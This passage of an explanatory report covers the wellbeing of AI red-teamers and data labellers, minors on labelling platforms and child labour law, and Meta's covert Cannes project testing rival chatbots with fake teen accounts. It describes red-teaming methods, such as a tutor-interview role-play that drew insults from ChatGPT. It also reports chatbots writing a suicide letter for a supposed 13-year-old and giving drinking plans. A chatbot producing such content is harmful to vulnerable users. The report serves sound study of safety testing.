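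They present their piece as an essay, not as the result of a particular empirical study. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the essay as well as *AURA* and *When Testing AI Tests Us*, and both the essay and *When Testing AI Tests Us* cite *AURA* on moral injury, so their agreement does not amount to three independent findings.

### When testers are the targets

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when people try to make a chatbot insult their own group. They worked with students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, derogatorily called *jibangdae* ("regional universities"). Many Koreans assume these graduates are less able, and the prejudice affects hiring and even marriage.

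The researchers advertised on two online forums, and 117 people expressed interest. They selected 20, aged 19 to 38, after asking about bad experiences with the stereotype. They also gave applicants a questionnaire on trauma symptoms and excluded seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance.

Each participant had a 20-minute introduction and then spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. They could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and afterwards offered a short meditation, an interview and a debriefing.

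The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. Many attacks drew on things that outsiders might not think of. One participant who had worked as a private tutor had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood want tutors from prestigious universities. They asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then gossips about the tutor to a friend. ChatGPT added insults of its own, including that the tutor looked shabby.

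Participants filled in the same psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A value of 1 means that most people changed in the same direction, but not necessarily by much.

| Measure | Change after red-teaming | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
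| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |

The rise in distress is unlikely to be chance. The fall in esteem for the group is less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and the researchers tested several measures. Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and accepting the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them.

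Knowing that the output was synthetic did not always help. One participant heard the chatbot's insults as the voice of "the whole world", because the model had learned from what people write. An insult that seems to summarise public opinion is harder to dismiss than one from a single bigot. Failed attacks were often a relief, but one participant felt ashamed of having to present *jibangdae* students as inferior to make the attempt.

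Most participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Participants took pride in successful attacks, learned how easily users can manipulate chatbots and felt that they were protecting others from the same prejudice. Kim and colleagues describe this as empowerment.

The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence for the costs. Participants reported the benefits in interviews with researchers who had just taught them why red-teaming matters. The questionnaires didn't measure empowerment, and neither positive emotions nor self-esteem rose. But people can find painful work worthwhile without feeling happier just after it, so we shouldn't dismiss what the participants said.

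### Do the best testers pay the most?

Everyone in Kim and colleagues' study belonged to the stereotyped group, so it can't show whether outsiders would have been just as distressed after 45 minutes of provoking insults from a chatbot. It also can't show whether the participants would have been just as distressed after talking about discrimination for 45 minutes without a chatbot. The researchers cite earlier work in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Members may have noticed more of the harm, been hurt more by it, or both.

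Among the 20 participants, too few for firm conclusions, those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem, and those who were more frustrated had a larger rise in negative emotions. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a tension between success in exposing bias and wellbeing, but they report no correlation between successful attacks and distress. Effort and frustration don't measure success, and someone may be frustrated because the attacks keep failing.

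Participants who were more satisfied with their university had a smaller rise in distress. So the people with the most useful experience may not be the most vulnerable. Someone who has faced a prejudice and come to terms with it may know just as well how it sounds, and be less distressed by using that knowledge. If so, excluding every member of a targeted group would be a poor way to protect them. But the study excluded the applicants with the most worrying symptoms and lasted one closely supervised session, so it probably understates the distress that would occur if a company recruited without screening and kept people on for months.

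### How far the findings on moderators carry over

The findings on moderators apply best to people who read or label harmful text that they did not choose. Text alone can affect them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers repeatedly asked people who labelled toxic text how the task affected their wellbeing. Counting each person's most negative answer, 62.3% said it affected them more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text. The far lower figures for Sparrow count individual surveys instead of each person's most negative answer, so part of the gap comes from the method. Reviewing real ChatGPT conversations may be harder in one respect, because a user who writes about suicide is a real person whom the reviewer can't comfort.

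Illness rates among moderators are a poor predictor of those among red-teamers, because many moderators judge hundreds of images and videos a day, while Kim and colleagues' participants made about four attacks in 45 minutes. If moderation does harm mainly through its volume, red-teamers should have less secondary trauma than moderators. They could still feel more guilt, which the large moderator surveys did not measure.

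Automation may make the two jobs more alike. When one AI model attacks another, nobody has to play the abuser, but someone may still have to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used simulated attacks without human participants, but the research team still had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. The paper concludes that people who review automated attacks face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers. Unlike manual red-teamers, reviewers also cannot choose the topic.

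A study could separate the effect of writing from that of reading by pairing participants at random. One person in each pair would attack a chatbot, and the other would read the same conversation at the same pace. If the attackers felt worse, the cause would have to be their part in producing the material. Half of the pairs could belong to the group that the material targets, which would also show whether members of that group suffer more than other people.

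To learn whether red-teaming causes lasting harm, researchers would need to assess professional red-teamers before they start the job, and again several months and a year later, even if they have quit. They would need clinical interviews for PTSD and depression, and separate measures of guilt, secondary trauma and attitudes towards the people whom testers imitate. They could measure exposure much better than the moderator surveys did, because AI companies can log every prompt and reply instead of relying on workers' memories.

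## How do minors come to do this work, and does child labour law forbid it?

Data platforms generally admit only adults, but some teenagers have done this work by using an adult's account. Under international law, nobody under 18 may do work likely to harm their health, safety or morals. That should rule out the most distressing tasks, but each country decides which jobs count as harmful. The main EU and US child labour rules protect only employees, and platforms usually treat their workers as self-employed.

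### Teenagers on data platforms

The best-known investigation is WIRED's *Underage Workers Are Training AI* (Rowe, 2023). It centres on a Pakistani worker whom Rowe calls Hassan. He was 15 when he began doing small tasks on the platform Toloka during the pandemic, earning about $1 to $2 an hour, several times Pakistan's minimum wage. Toloka required workers to be adults, so he registered with a relative's details. Three other workers in Pakistan and Kenya told Rowe they had also joined platforms as minors. One of them, who started on Appen at 16, said he and his friends labelled data late into the night after school, often for eight hours or more.

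Hassan later moved to UHRS, Microsoft's own task platform. He recalled that while still under 18 he had to classify accounts of rape, descriptions of murders, hate speech and sexualised images of minors, and said this still affected his mental health. This is one person's memory of tasks that outsiders can't inspect. But the route he described is plausible, because a teenager who joins a platform for harmless tasks can easily be offered harmful ones on the same platform.

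More recent evidence comes from Venezuela, although it also dates from the pandemic. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a family who had returned there from Colombia after both parents lost their income. A friend told them about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks. The parents hesitated because setting up an account took a lot of effort, so their 13-year-old son opened one on Hive himself. Using an old computer that the government had given to schoolchildren, he labelled cars, signs, buildings and roads until he had earned 18 cents.

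His father then tried it and made just over $2 on his first day. Soon the whole family was working, especially the children, because their schools were closed. The children specialised in road images, while their mother identified supermarket products. In December 2020 the family earned $20 in one day, but within months the pay had fallen so much that they no longer earned the $5 a week on Hive that they needed to withdraw any money.

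Nothing Posada reports suggests that the children saw violent or sexual material. It is also hard to see the boy as the victim of a recruiter, since he opened the account on his own initiative, his family needed the money, and the task was not upsetting. Any law that covers both him and Hassan has to deal with two very different jobs.

### How many minors do this work?

Nobody knows how many minors work on these platforms, according to UNICEF's February 2026 brief *New frontiers in child labour*. Child labour surveys do not systematically record whether a child's work came through a platform, and studies of platforms are generally not designed to find children. Shared accounts also hide many of the minors who work on them.

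Rowe's article contains the closest thing to a count. At her request, Hassan polled a Telegram group of almost 10,000 UHRS workers, and about a fifth of the 96 people who answered (roughly 19) said they were under 18. Young people may have been more willing to answer another young worker, and nobody checked respondents' ages, so we can't apply that fraction to the rest of the group. But the poll makes it very unlikely that Hassan was a rare exception.

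In China, some students do data labelling openly, as part of their education. Rest of World's *China’s AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* reported in 2023 that labelling companies were hiring students from vocational schools. The manager of one firm said 60% of its annotators were students. These students worked 48 hours a week, over six days, for at least half a year. They earned 3,000 to 4,000 yuan ($409 to $545) a month, of which their schools took 600 to 1,000 yuan. The owner of another business estimated that interns made up 20% to 30% of all data annotators in China.

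At Mengdong, a labelling firm whose founder also runs a vocational school, 1,461 students brought in more than 19 million yuan ($2.6 million) in 2021. Managers told Rest of World that firms use interns because they can pay them less and do not have to cover their social security. Many students cannot easily refuse because they need an internship to graduate, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the Rest of World report.

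These interns may not all be minors, because Chinese vocational schools teach both teenagers of 15 to 17 and young adults, and the reports do not give the interns' ages. The estimate of 20% to 30% is also one businessman's guess. Official figures do not help, because the Chinese authorities have repeatedly failed to give the United Nations detailed data on child labour violations, according to *Genuine Free Choice* (2026), a report by Chinese Human Rights Defenders. The report also found that the government enforces its protections for minors and student interns inconsistently.

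Some teenagers label data without being exploited. For *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 179 school pupils volunteered through science outreach events to mark damaged buildings in aerial photographs. An estimate that counted them alongside Hassan would be a poor measure of harm.

### What identity checks can and cannot do

Checking identity documents at registration lets a platform confirm that the account's owner is an adult, but not who uses the account later. Families in many countries share one account and take turns, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation into the black market for data workers' accounts. Strangers also rent and sell accounts, usually so that someone in a poor country can earn the rates paid in a rich one.

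The investigation does not mention minors, and most people who use these accounts are probably adults trying to earn more. But an adults-only rule is hard to enforce if the platform does not know who is working. Outlier, a platform on which people write prompts and rank chatbot answers, told AlgorithmWatch that everyone must pass an identity check before starting work and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. It did not answer directly when asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks.

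The obvious response is to check more often, but this can burden workers, as a dispute in Europe shows. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the American company that runs Outlier, with the data protection authorities of France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of forcing workers to undergo "invasive biometric verification" before they can earn money. More than 900,000 people work on Outlier, so a check meant to catch a few of them affects many others.

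The complaints make three main claims, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). Workers say they had to go through repeated face checks run by the company Persona, that advertising and analytics tools tracked them while they worked, and that Scale AI did not answer when they asked for their own data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that workers had to submit identity documents and a video of their face, and that the checks were repeated without explanation. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale AI denies the claims and says it discloses its practices to workers, who have to consent to them.

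The complaints matter for any plan to keep minors out, though none of them is about age. Workers can't change their faces after a leak, as they could a password. A worker whom the software fails to recognise may lose a day's pay, or the account. Someone who depends on Outlier for rent can't easily refuse consent.

However, some of the alleged surveillance would not help to enforce an age limit. Trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook do not establish who is working. A platform could ask an outside service to confirm only that a worker is an adult, without keeping the documents itself, and require face checks only from people who open a batch of distressing material. Someone labelling supermarket products would then never need to scan their face. This would miss some borrowed accounts, but it would limit face checks to the tasks where a child could be badly hurt.

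### The international labour conventions

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that sets labour standards. Its conventions are treaties that bind the governments that ratify them, and those governments are responsible for regulating companies. The ILO's *Minimum Age Convention* (1973), or Convention 138, divides work by minors into three categories.

Anyone who has reached the national minimum age may do ordinary work. Each government chooses that age, but it may not be below 15 or below the age at which compulsory schooling ends. Countries with less developed economies and schools may start at 14.

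National law may allow younger children, aged 13 to 15, to do light work that is unlikely to harm their health or development and does not interfere with school. Where the general minimum age is 14, light work can begin at 12. The national authority must decide which activities qualify and how many hours children may work. UNICEF considers that a range of online activities could count as light work, but notes that there is little guidance on when acceptable work becomes child labour.

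Hazardous work is any work "likely to jeopardise the health, safety or morals of young persons", and the minimum age for it is 18. Governments decide which jobs count as hazardous after consulting employers' and workers' organisations. They may also allow hazardous work from 16 if the young people have been properly trained for the job and their health, safety and morals are fully protected.

Convention 138 covers "employment or work", so a government cannot satisfy it by protecting only employees. It therefore suits platforms better than most later laws do, although its drafters were thinking of mines and factories. However, a government whose economy is insufficiently developed may at first apply the convention only to certain sectors. The compulsory sectors include mining, manufacturing and transport, but online data work does not clearly belong to any of them.

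The convention also exempts work that is an integral part of a course of education or training and is done under conditions set by the authorities. Chinese firms that take on student interns could cite this exemption, but it would apply poorly to, for example, a nursing student who had to spend six months labelling images to get a diploma.

The Worst Forms of Child Labour Convention of 1999 (Convention 182) has neither gap, and every ILO member has ratified it. It applies to everyone under 18 and requires governments to act urgently against slavery, prostitution, the use of children in crime, and work "likely to harm the health, safety or morals of children". A job that fits this last description is legally among the worst forms of child labour, even if the child does it in comfort at home.

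The ILO's *Worst Forms of Child Labour Recommendation* (Recommendation 190, 1999) lists what governments should consider when they decide which work is hazardous. It is not binding, but Convention 182 requires governments to take this list into account. Most of the list concerns physical dangers such as heavy loads and machinery, but it also includes long hours, night work, and work that exposes children to "physical, psychological or sexual abuse".

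Exposure to abuse most naturally means that the working child is abused, for instance when a supervisor humiliates an apprentice. A teenager who provokes a chatbot into insulting her comes closer to this than one who reads a stranger's account of a rape. Governments do not have to decide whether reading about abuse all day counts as exposure, because the list gives only examples. They can bar minors from distressing material simply because it is likely to harm their mental health.

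Both conventions protect morals as well as health, so a government could bar a 17-year-old from labelling pornography without showing that the work would make anyone ill. Convention 182 separately prohibits the use of a child "for the production of pornography". The drafters presumably had in mind children who appear in it, but paying a 17-year-old to make an image generator produce pornography would come uncomfortably close to that wording. Reviewing child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the reviewer's age.

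### Children's rights and European law

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, explicitly covers mental harm. Article 32 gives children the right to protection from work that is hazardous, interferes with their education, or is harmful to their "health or physical, mental, spiritual, moral or social development". The article applies to "any work", whatever the contract.

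The article does not name a minimum age or list any jobs, so governments again have to decide both. In 2021 the committee that monitors the convention urged governments to ensure their laws protect children who work online. UNICEF explains that the committee was concerned with children who become economic actors by creating and sharing content. That work is closer to running a video channel than to rating chatbots.

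EU Directive 94/33, on the protection of young people at work, is more specific. Member states must prohibit anyone under 18 from doing work that is "objectively beyond their physical or psychological capacity". Because of the word "objectively", a teenager's own confidence that she can cope is not enough. The directive makes an exception for adolescents when the work is indispensable to their vocational training and a competent person supervises them.

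Employers must also assess the risks before a young person starts work, and again whenever working conditions change significantly. The directive's list of points to examine includes the workplace, equipment, and physical, biological and chemical agents, but it doesn't mention disturbing content. An employer could follow the list carefully and still miss that danger, though this would not excuse giving a young person work beyond their psychological capacity.

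The directive's main weakness is that it covers only young people with an employment contract or employment relationship. A platform worker who really is self-employed is not covered. Whether someone is self-employed depends on national law and the facts of the work as well as the contract, so a platform cannot avoid the directive simply by calling its workers freelancers.

### US law

The Fair Labor Standards Act prohibits employers from using "oppressive child labor". For 16- and 17-year-olds, this means work in occupations that the Secretary of Labor has declared to be "particularly hazardous" or "detrimental to their health or well-being".

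The second phrase could easily cover psychological harm. But it has no effect until the Secretary issues an order, and the seventeen orders for work outside farming all concern physical dangers, such as explosives, mining, logging, roofing, demolition, radioactive substances, power-driven saws, meat-processing machines and commercial dough mixers. Federal law therefore doesn't bar a 17-year-old from a job reading descriptions of torture, and it doesn't limit working hours at that age. Some states have stricter rules.

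Children of 14 and 15 have more protection, because they may do only jobs the Department of Labor has approved, and only for limited hours. Office work and computer programming are on the approved list, so even a 15-year-old could probably be employed to label street photographs.

The Act does not cover independent contractors, but it defines "employ" very broadly, to include "to suffer or permit to work". Congress took this phrase from older state laws against child labour, which used it to cover factory owners who let children work for a middleman. To decide whether a worker is an employee, courts look at how far the worker depends economically on the business rather than at what the contract calls them. A teenager whose pay, tasks and access are all controlled by one platform might well be its employee.

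This makes no difference for workers abroad, because the Act's child labour rules do not apply to work done in a foreign country. A San Francisco company that engages a 15-year-old in Nairobi has to follow Kenyan law, but not these rules.

### A 16-year-old on a platform

Suppose a 16-year-old who has finished compulsory schooling joins a platform that pays by the task. Her country's minimum age for work is 15. For two months she draws boxes around cars and road signs in street photographs. Then the platform offers her better-paid work, reading messages from people who are thinking about harming themselves and rating how well a chatbot answers them. Some of the answers are kind and sensible, and others encourage self-harm.

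| Rule | Street photographs | Answers about self-harm | Covers the self-employed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 138 | Permits | Forbids if likely to jeopardise health or morals, with a narrow exception from 16 | Yes |
| Convention 182 | Permits, unless the hours or conditions are harmful | Forbids if likely to harm health or morals | Yes |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Permits, unless it interferes with education | Forbids if likely to harm mental development | Yes |
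| EU Directive 94/33 | Permits, with limits on hours | Forbids if beyond her psychological capacity | No |
| US Fair Labor Standards Act | Permits | Permits, because no order covers it | No |

None of these rules prevents her from labelling the photographs unless the circumstances make the work harmful. If she worked until two in the morning, as the Kenyan teenagers on Appen may have done, her government would have reason under Recommendation 190 to treat even this task as hazardous.

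Whether child labour law forbids the self-harm task depends almost entirely on the word "likely". Without studies of 16-year-olds, a government would have to infer the risk from the surveys of adult moderators, in which daily exposure was associated with more distress. An employer could object that this association does not show that a typical worker becomes ill.

That sets the bar too high. Child labour law can forbid minors to work as roofers even if most of them would never fall. A job is hazardous if it carries a serious risk that minors should not have to take, and reading about self-harm is a poor job for a teenager, who may be self-harming or have friends who are. It is harder to say whether a short batch of mild conversations is hazardous. A government would do better to name the tasks it forbids than to let each platform decide which ones are likely to cause harm.

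Her government could use the exception for 16-year-olds only if it made sure that her health was fully protected, and nothing in the surveys of moderators suggests that any employer can promise this even to adults. The exception makes more sense for an apprentice electrician, because a supervisor can remove the danger by switching off the current.

If the teenager were an employee in the EU, the new task would probably count as a significant change in her working conditions, so her employer would have to reassess the risks before she started it. On a platform, the task might appear as a new tile on her dashboard, with nobody responsible for noticing the change.

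### Who would be liable?

The treaties do not make any company directly liable. Convention 138 requires national law to define who is responsible for compliance and to make employers keep a register of the under-18s whom they employ or who work for them. A platform that officially has no minors will have an empty register, so an inspector could not tell from the register whether the platform was keeping minors out.

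In an EU country, the answer would depend on whether the teenager was really self-employed. If a court decided that the platform had misclassified her, the platform would be her employer and would have broken the national rules that implement the directive. If an outsourcing firm had engaged her, that firm would be the more likely defendant. The AI developer, which wrote the self-harm task and wanted the ratings, would usually have no employment relationship with her.

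In the United States, proving that she was an employee would not make this task unlawful, because 16-year-old employees are allowed to do it. Misclassification would matter if she were 15, because 15-year-olds may do only the work on an approved list.

If she lived in Kenya or Pakistan, local child labour law would apply, but an inspector might find no office to visit and no manager to question. UNICEF points out that most enforcement assumes an identifiable employer and workplace, whereas online work may cross borders, take place at home and involve several companies. Parents may arrange the work. The ILO's new convention on platform work, C193, has a clause on child labour, but its effect will depend on how governments apply it.

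The ILO suggests stronger measures in Recommendation 190. Governments could prosecute their own nationals for offences committed abroad, and could withdraw operating permits from businesses that persistently break the rules. In AI, the first measure might allow an American or European prosecutor to pursue managers who knowingly used children in another country, but it would do little about managers who never asked how old their workers were.

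A borrowed account makes all of this harder. If the 16-year-old works under her father's name, the platform can argue that the family deceived it, and her father may fear getting into trouble. She also has reason to keep quiet, because reporting a disturbing task would mean revealing her age and losing the account, perhaps with money still in it. Although the law was supposed to protect him, Hassan asked Rowe not to use his real name because he feared legal action.

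The law could hold platforms responsible for taking reasonable steps to find out who does their most harmful tasks, and guarantee that minors who come forward keep what they have earned. Without these measures, children have the most to lose if they are discovered.

### Would a ban protect teenagers?

A practical argument for a strict minimum age of 18 for all data work is that an inspector can check a date of birth, but can't read every task to see how upsetting it is. Tasks also change without warning. Hassan began with ordinary data work and ended up reading about rape. If minors were allowed to do only ordinary data work, someone would have had to take him off the job before his tasks changed. The parents of a working teenager may be unable to judge the danger, and a family short of money is under pressure not to ask.

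Their opponents reply that a ban does not remove a child's need for money, and may leave only worse ways to earn it. The classic example is from Bangladesh, where garment factories dismissed tens of thousands of children in 1993 because they feared a US law against imports made with child labour. According to UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997*, follow-up visits found that some of the children had gone on to crush stones, hustle on the streets or work as prostitutes.

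A ban can also fail by making child labour cheaper. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) studied India's 1986 ban on employing children under 14 in certain occupations. The paper compared children just below the age limit with those just above it, before and after the ban. Children's wages fell relative to those of older workers, and more children worked. The researchers' explanation is that employers who risked a fine paid children less, so poor families needed more work from their children to reach the same income.

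Something similar could happen on data platforms. The platform pays the same rate whoever does the task, but someone working on another person's account may have to give up part of the pay. A Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that the owner of a Canadian account paid him half of its earnings. A teenager renting an account on those terms would have to work twice as long to earn as much as someone registered in their own name, and would have even less protection.

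These studies are a good argument against sudden bans on whole occupations and against unenforced bans, but they offer much less evidence on keeping teenagers away from particular tasks. A Bangladeshi child who lost a factory job lost all the income from it, while a 16-year-old barred from rating answers about self-harm can still label photographs. No researcher has followed teenagers after a data platform excluded them, so we don't know what they do instead.

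The stronger position is therefore a strict minimum age of 18 for distressing tasks and a lower one for harmless labelling. Posada's 13-year-old could then label road images for a few hours a week, under his own name and outside school hours, if his country classed this as light work. Nobody under 18 could label harmful content or red-team for it. The exception for 16-year-olds should not apply to these tasks until someone can show how to protect those workers fully.

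This works only if platforms can tell the two kinds of task apart. That is easy when a developer orders ratings of answers about self-harm, because the developer chose the subject. It is much harder with real conversations, where a question about homework can turn into a confession. Only adults should review real conversations, even if most of those conversations are mundane.

Pay is the other difficulty with letting minors do only harmless tasks. The Venezuelan family had their best day on a task called "Beast Mode", which only involved labelling objects in apartments but paid more than anything they had done before. If distressing tasks pay more than harmless ones, as they arguably should, teenagers will have a reason to borrow an adult's account to reach them. A platform that lets minors do the harmless tasks would still have to check who was doing the distressing ones.

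## Should minors help to test AI systems made for them?

Teenagers in small supervised workshops have found faults in AI systems, mostly stereotypes and false information. Adults have usually done the testing on suicide, drugs and sex, often by pretending to be teenagers. They are imperfect stand-ins, but there are better ways to improve these tests than showing minors what a chatbot says about suicide.

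### Why involve minors at all?

Many minors use AI, so a company that tests only with adults leaves out many of the people who will use its product. According to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report*, 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds have used AI in some form. That may include much more than chatbots, but 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*. The British organisation Internet Matters found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds used chatbots despite a minimum age of 13, as The Decoder reported in *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*.

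Adults may also not know how young people currently talk. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to identify the AI agents in an online group. One pupil noticed that some members said "hey fam", which the pupil hadn't heard anyone say for about three years. An adult imitating a teenager can easily use outdated slang too.

Some young people deliberately use coded language. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful teen videos from the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai and found 13 types of innocent-sounding jargon that stood for harmful behaviour. A filter that looks for explicit words will miss this jargon. But the researchers worked out what it meant by studying the videos, so testers can learn at least some of it without having a teenager test a chatbot.

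The last premise is based on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters that affect them. Adults must give those views due weight, according to the child's age and maturity. A chatbot made for teenagers affects them.

Together these premises are a good argument that developers should learn from minors, but they don't show that minors should do the red-teaming. A company can ask teenagers what its chatbot gets wrong without asking them to provoke its worst answers, and Article 3 of the same Convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration.

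A test that is better at finding faults may also expose the tester to more harmful material. Suppose a 14-year-old with an eating disorder persuades a chatbot to write a starvation diet. The developer has learned about a serious fault, but the child now has the diet. An adult tester might also find the answer upsetting, but is less likely to be among the people it could hurt most. Minimum-age rules on hazardous work also support using adults for such tests.

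### What teenagers have found

Published accounts of "classroom" red-teaming do not always involve pupils. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop at TrustCon, a conference for people who work on online safety. The participants were professionals, academics and regulators. One played a person with depression who asked for the tallest buildings in New York, and the chatbot listed them. The finding is valuable, but the exercise would be unsuitable for a class of 15-year-olds.

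*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 17 participants aged 13 to 17, most of them girls with some experience of computing. Auditing means giving a system many inputs and examining the outputs for bias or other faults, so it overlaps with red-teaming. The researchers recruited the teenagers through community centres and after-school science and technology programmes in a city on the US East Coast. Parents consented, the teenagers gave their own agreement (assent), and each teenager received $10 an hour for a two-hour workshop.

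The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar by getting wrong, objectionable or potentially harmful outputs. The researchers told them not to enter personal information or anything inappropriate for school. After a first round, the group had a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI and tried again. They then used a tool that showed the images from two prompts side by side, such as "soccer player" and "ballet dancer", and wrote reports on what they found.

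Every teenager managed to break the AI. One asked for an entrepreneur at a desk and got a white man. Another, who crocheted, noticed that the stitches in a generated garment were not recognisable. Two girls at separate tables tried the term "brain rot", one of them because only people her age use it. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken the AI, and found harm in 19 of the 20 reports.

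These results show that teenagers can audit AI competently. They are weaker evidence that teenagers find what adults miss, because the study had no adult group for comparison and only 9.6% of the prompts were about trends among young people. Many of the other faults, such as gender stereotypes, are familiar to adult auditors. The lesson also shaped what the teenagers looked for. Prompts about race, gender and other aspects of identity rose from 11.4% of the total before the lesson to 48.4% afterwards.

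*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that teenagers add something. Over two weeks, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the model behind Effect House, a TikTok tool for making video filters. They decided what to test, analysed the results and presented them. The researchers checked the findings themselves and reached similar conclusions, though their counts of changes in race, gender and age differed slightly. The teenagers also thought to look for age bias, which professional audits seldom do. An adult can run the tests once someone has suggested that question, so a large part of a teenager's contribution may come before testing begins.

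Neither workshop shows whether minors could safely test for dangerous answers. Inappropriate content made up just 2.8% of the problems that the teenagers in Solyst's workshop identified, which is unsurprising because the prompts had to be suitable for school. Even so, one girl typed "why is my" into the search bar and felt uncomfortable when it suggested "why is my wife yelling at me?" In their reports, participants chose surprise and disgust more often than any other emotions. Disgust at a stereotype may be healthy, but it shows that audits can be unpleasant even when the topics are mild.

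### The Cannes project

In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had hired hundreds of adults to pose as minors in conversations with competitors' chatbots. Meta called the project Cannes, and the outsourcing firm Covalen ran it. The contractors tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, the work continued until at least 21 April 2026, and none of the three companies knew about it.

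Contractors created accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18, sent the chatbot prompts or images, and copied its replies into a spreadsheet. A separate spreadsheet listed the invented children's names, throwaway email addresses and passwords. In one round, which ended in August 2025, contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts.

WIRED examined 3,748 of the project's prompts. Hundreds were about suicide or self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. Others involved drugs or racial slurs. One contractor wrote as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills, and another as a girl hiding an eating disorder from her parents. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the images included knives, pills and nooses.

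Meta did not deny any of this. It called the tests a "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it did not train its models on competitors' answers. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service. OpenAI, whose terms forbid unsolicited safety testing, said it was looking into the matter. Google said it had not approved the tests and that its own checks showed Gemini had followed Google's policies.

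Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises red-teaming exercises, reviewed some of the prompts for WIRED. She said a long project with fake children's accounts was outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation, and worried that safety had become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour. Meta and its critics can both be right, although The Next Web concludes otherwise, because comparing how chatbots answer a suicidal teenager could help Meta both to protect its users and to learn about its competitors. The Decoder points out that the documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the answers.

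Meta had reason to improve its own chatbots. They violated its content policies up to 67% of the time in internal tests, according to an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The secrecy of Cannes is harder to defend on safety grounds. If a competitor's chatbot told a supposed 13-year-old where to buy pills, real 13-year-olds could have received the same answer, and Meta was able to warn the competitor.

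The project spared minors this work by giving it to adults, some of whom found it disturbing. "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't while doing this job," one former worker said. Workers had to write as children in crisis as well as read the replies, and role-playing may carry its own psychological risks. Some contractors also feared that they were generating or storing child sexual abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material did not qualify, but workers should have had a clear answer before writing any sexual prompts.

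### How well can adults stand in for minors?

Campaigners and researchers use the same method on a smaller scale. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write a suicide letter to their parents, as O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. Within two minutes, ChatGPT gave another of their invented teenagers a personal plan for getting drunk, according to *Fake friend*, Altiorem's summary of the group's report. The researchers also collected 1,200 responses through the interface for software developers and judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, found that Meta's chatbot would advise teen accounts on how to plan a suicide, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta's AI Chatbot*.

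We can't infer from the 53% how often real teenagers get harmful answers, because the researchers chose what to ask. But a developer doesn't need a realistic average to know that writing a suicide letter is a serious failure. It makes little difference whether the adult who asked for the letter sounded 13 or 30, as long as the chatbot had been told the user was 13.

Realistic prompts matter more when the chatbot passes a test than when it fails. A chatbot may respond well to an adult's "I am thinking about suicide" and badly to a joke or slang that a teenager would use to say the same thing. Nobody has published a comparison of the Cannes prompts with real teenagers' messages, so a good result in such a test might only show that a chatbot is safe for adults pretending to be teenagers.

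Experts can improve the other half of the test, judging whether an answer is good. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people aged 8 to 18. The practitioners read messages from fictional children about abuse, bullying, eating disorders and similar problems, and evaluated two real chatbot replies to each. They thought some replies that seemed appropriate could still do harm in practice.

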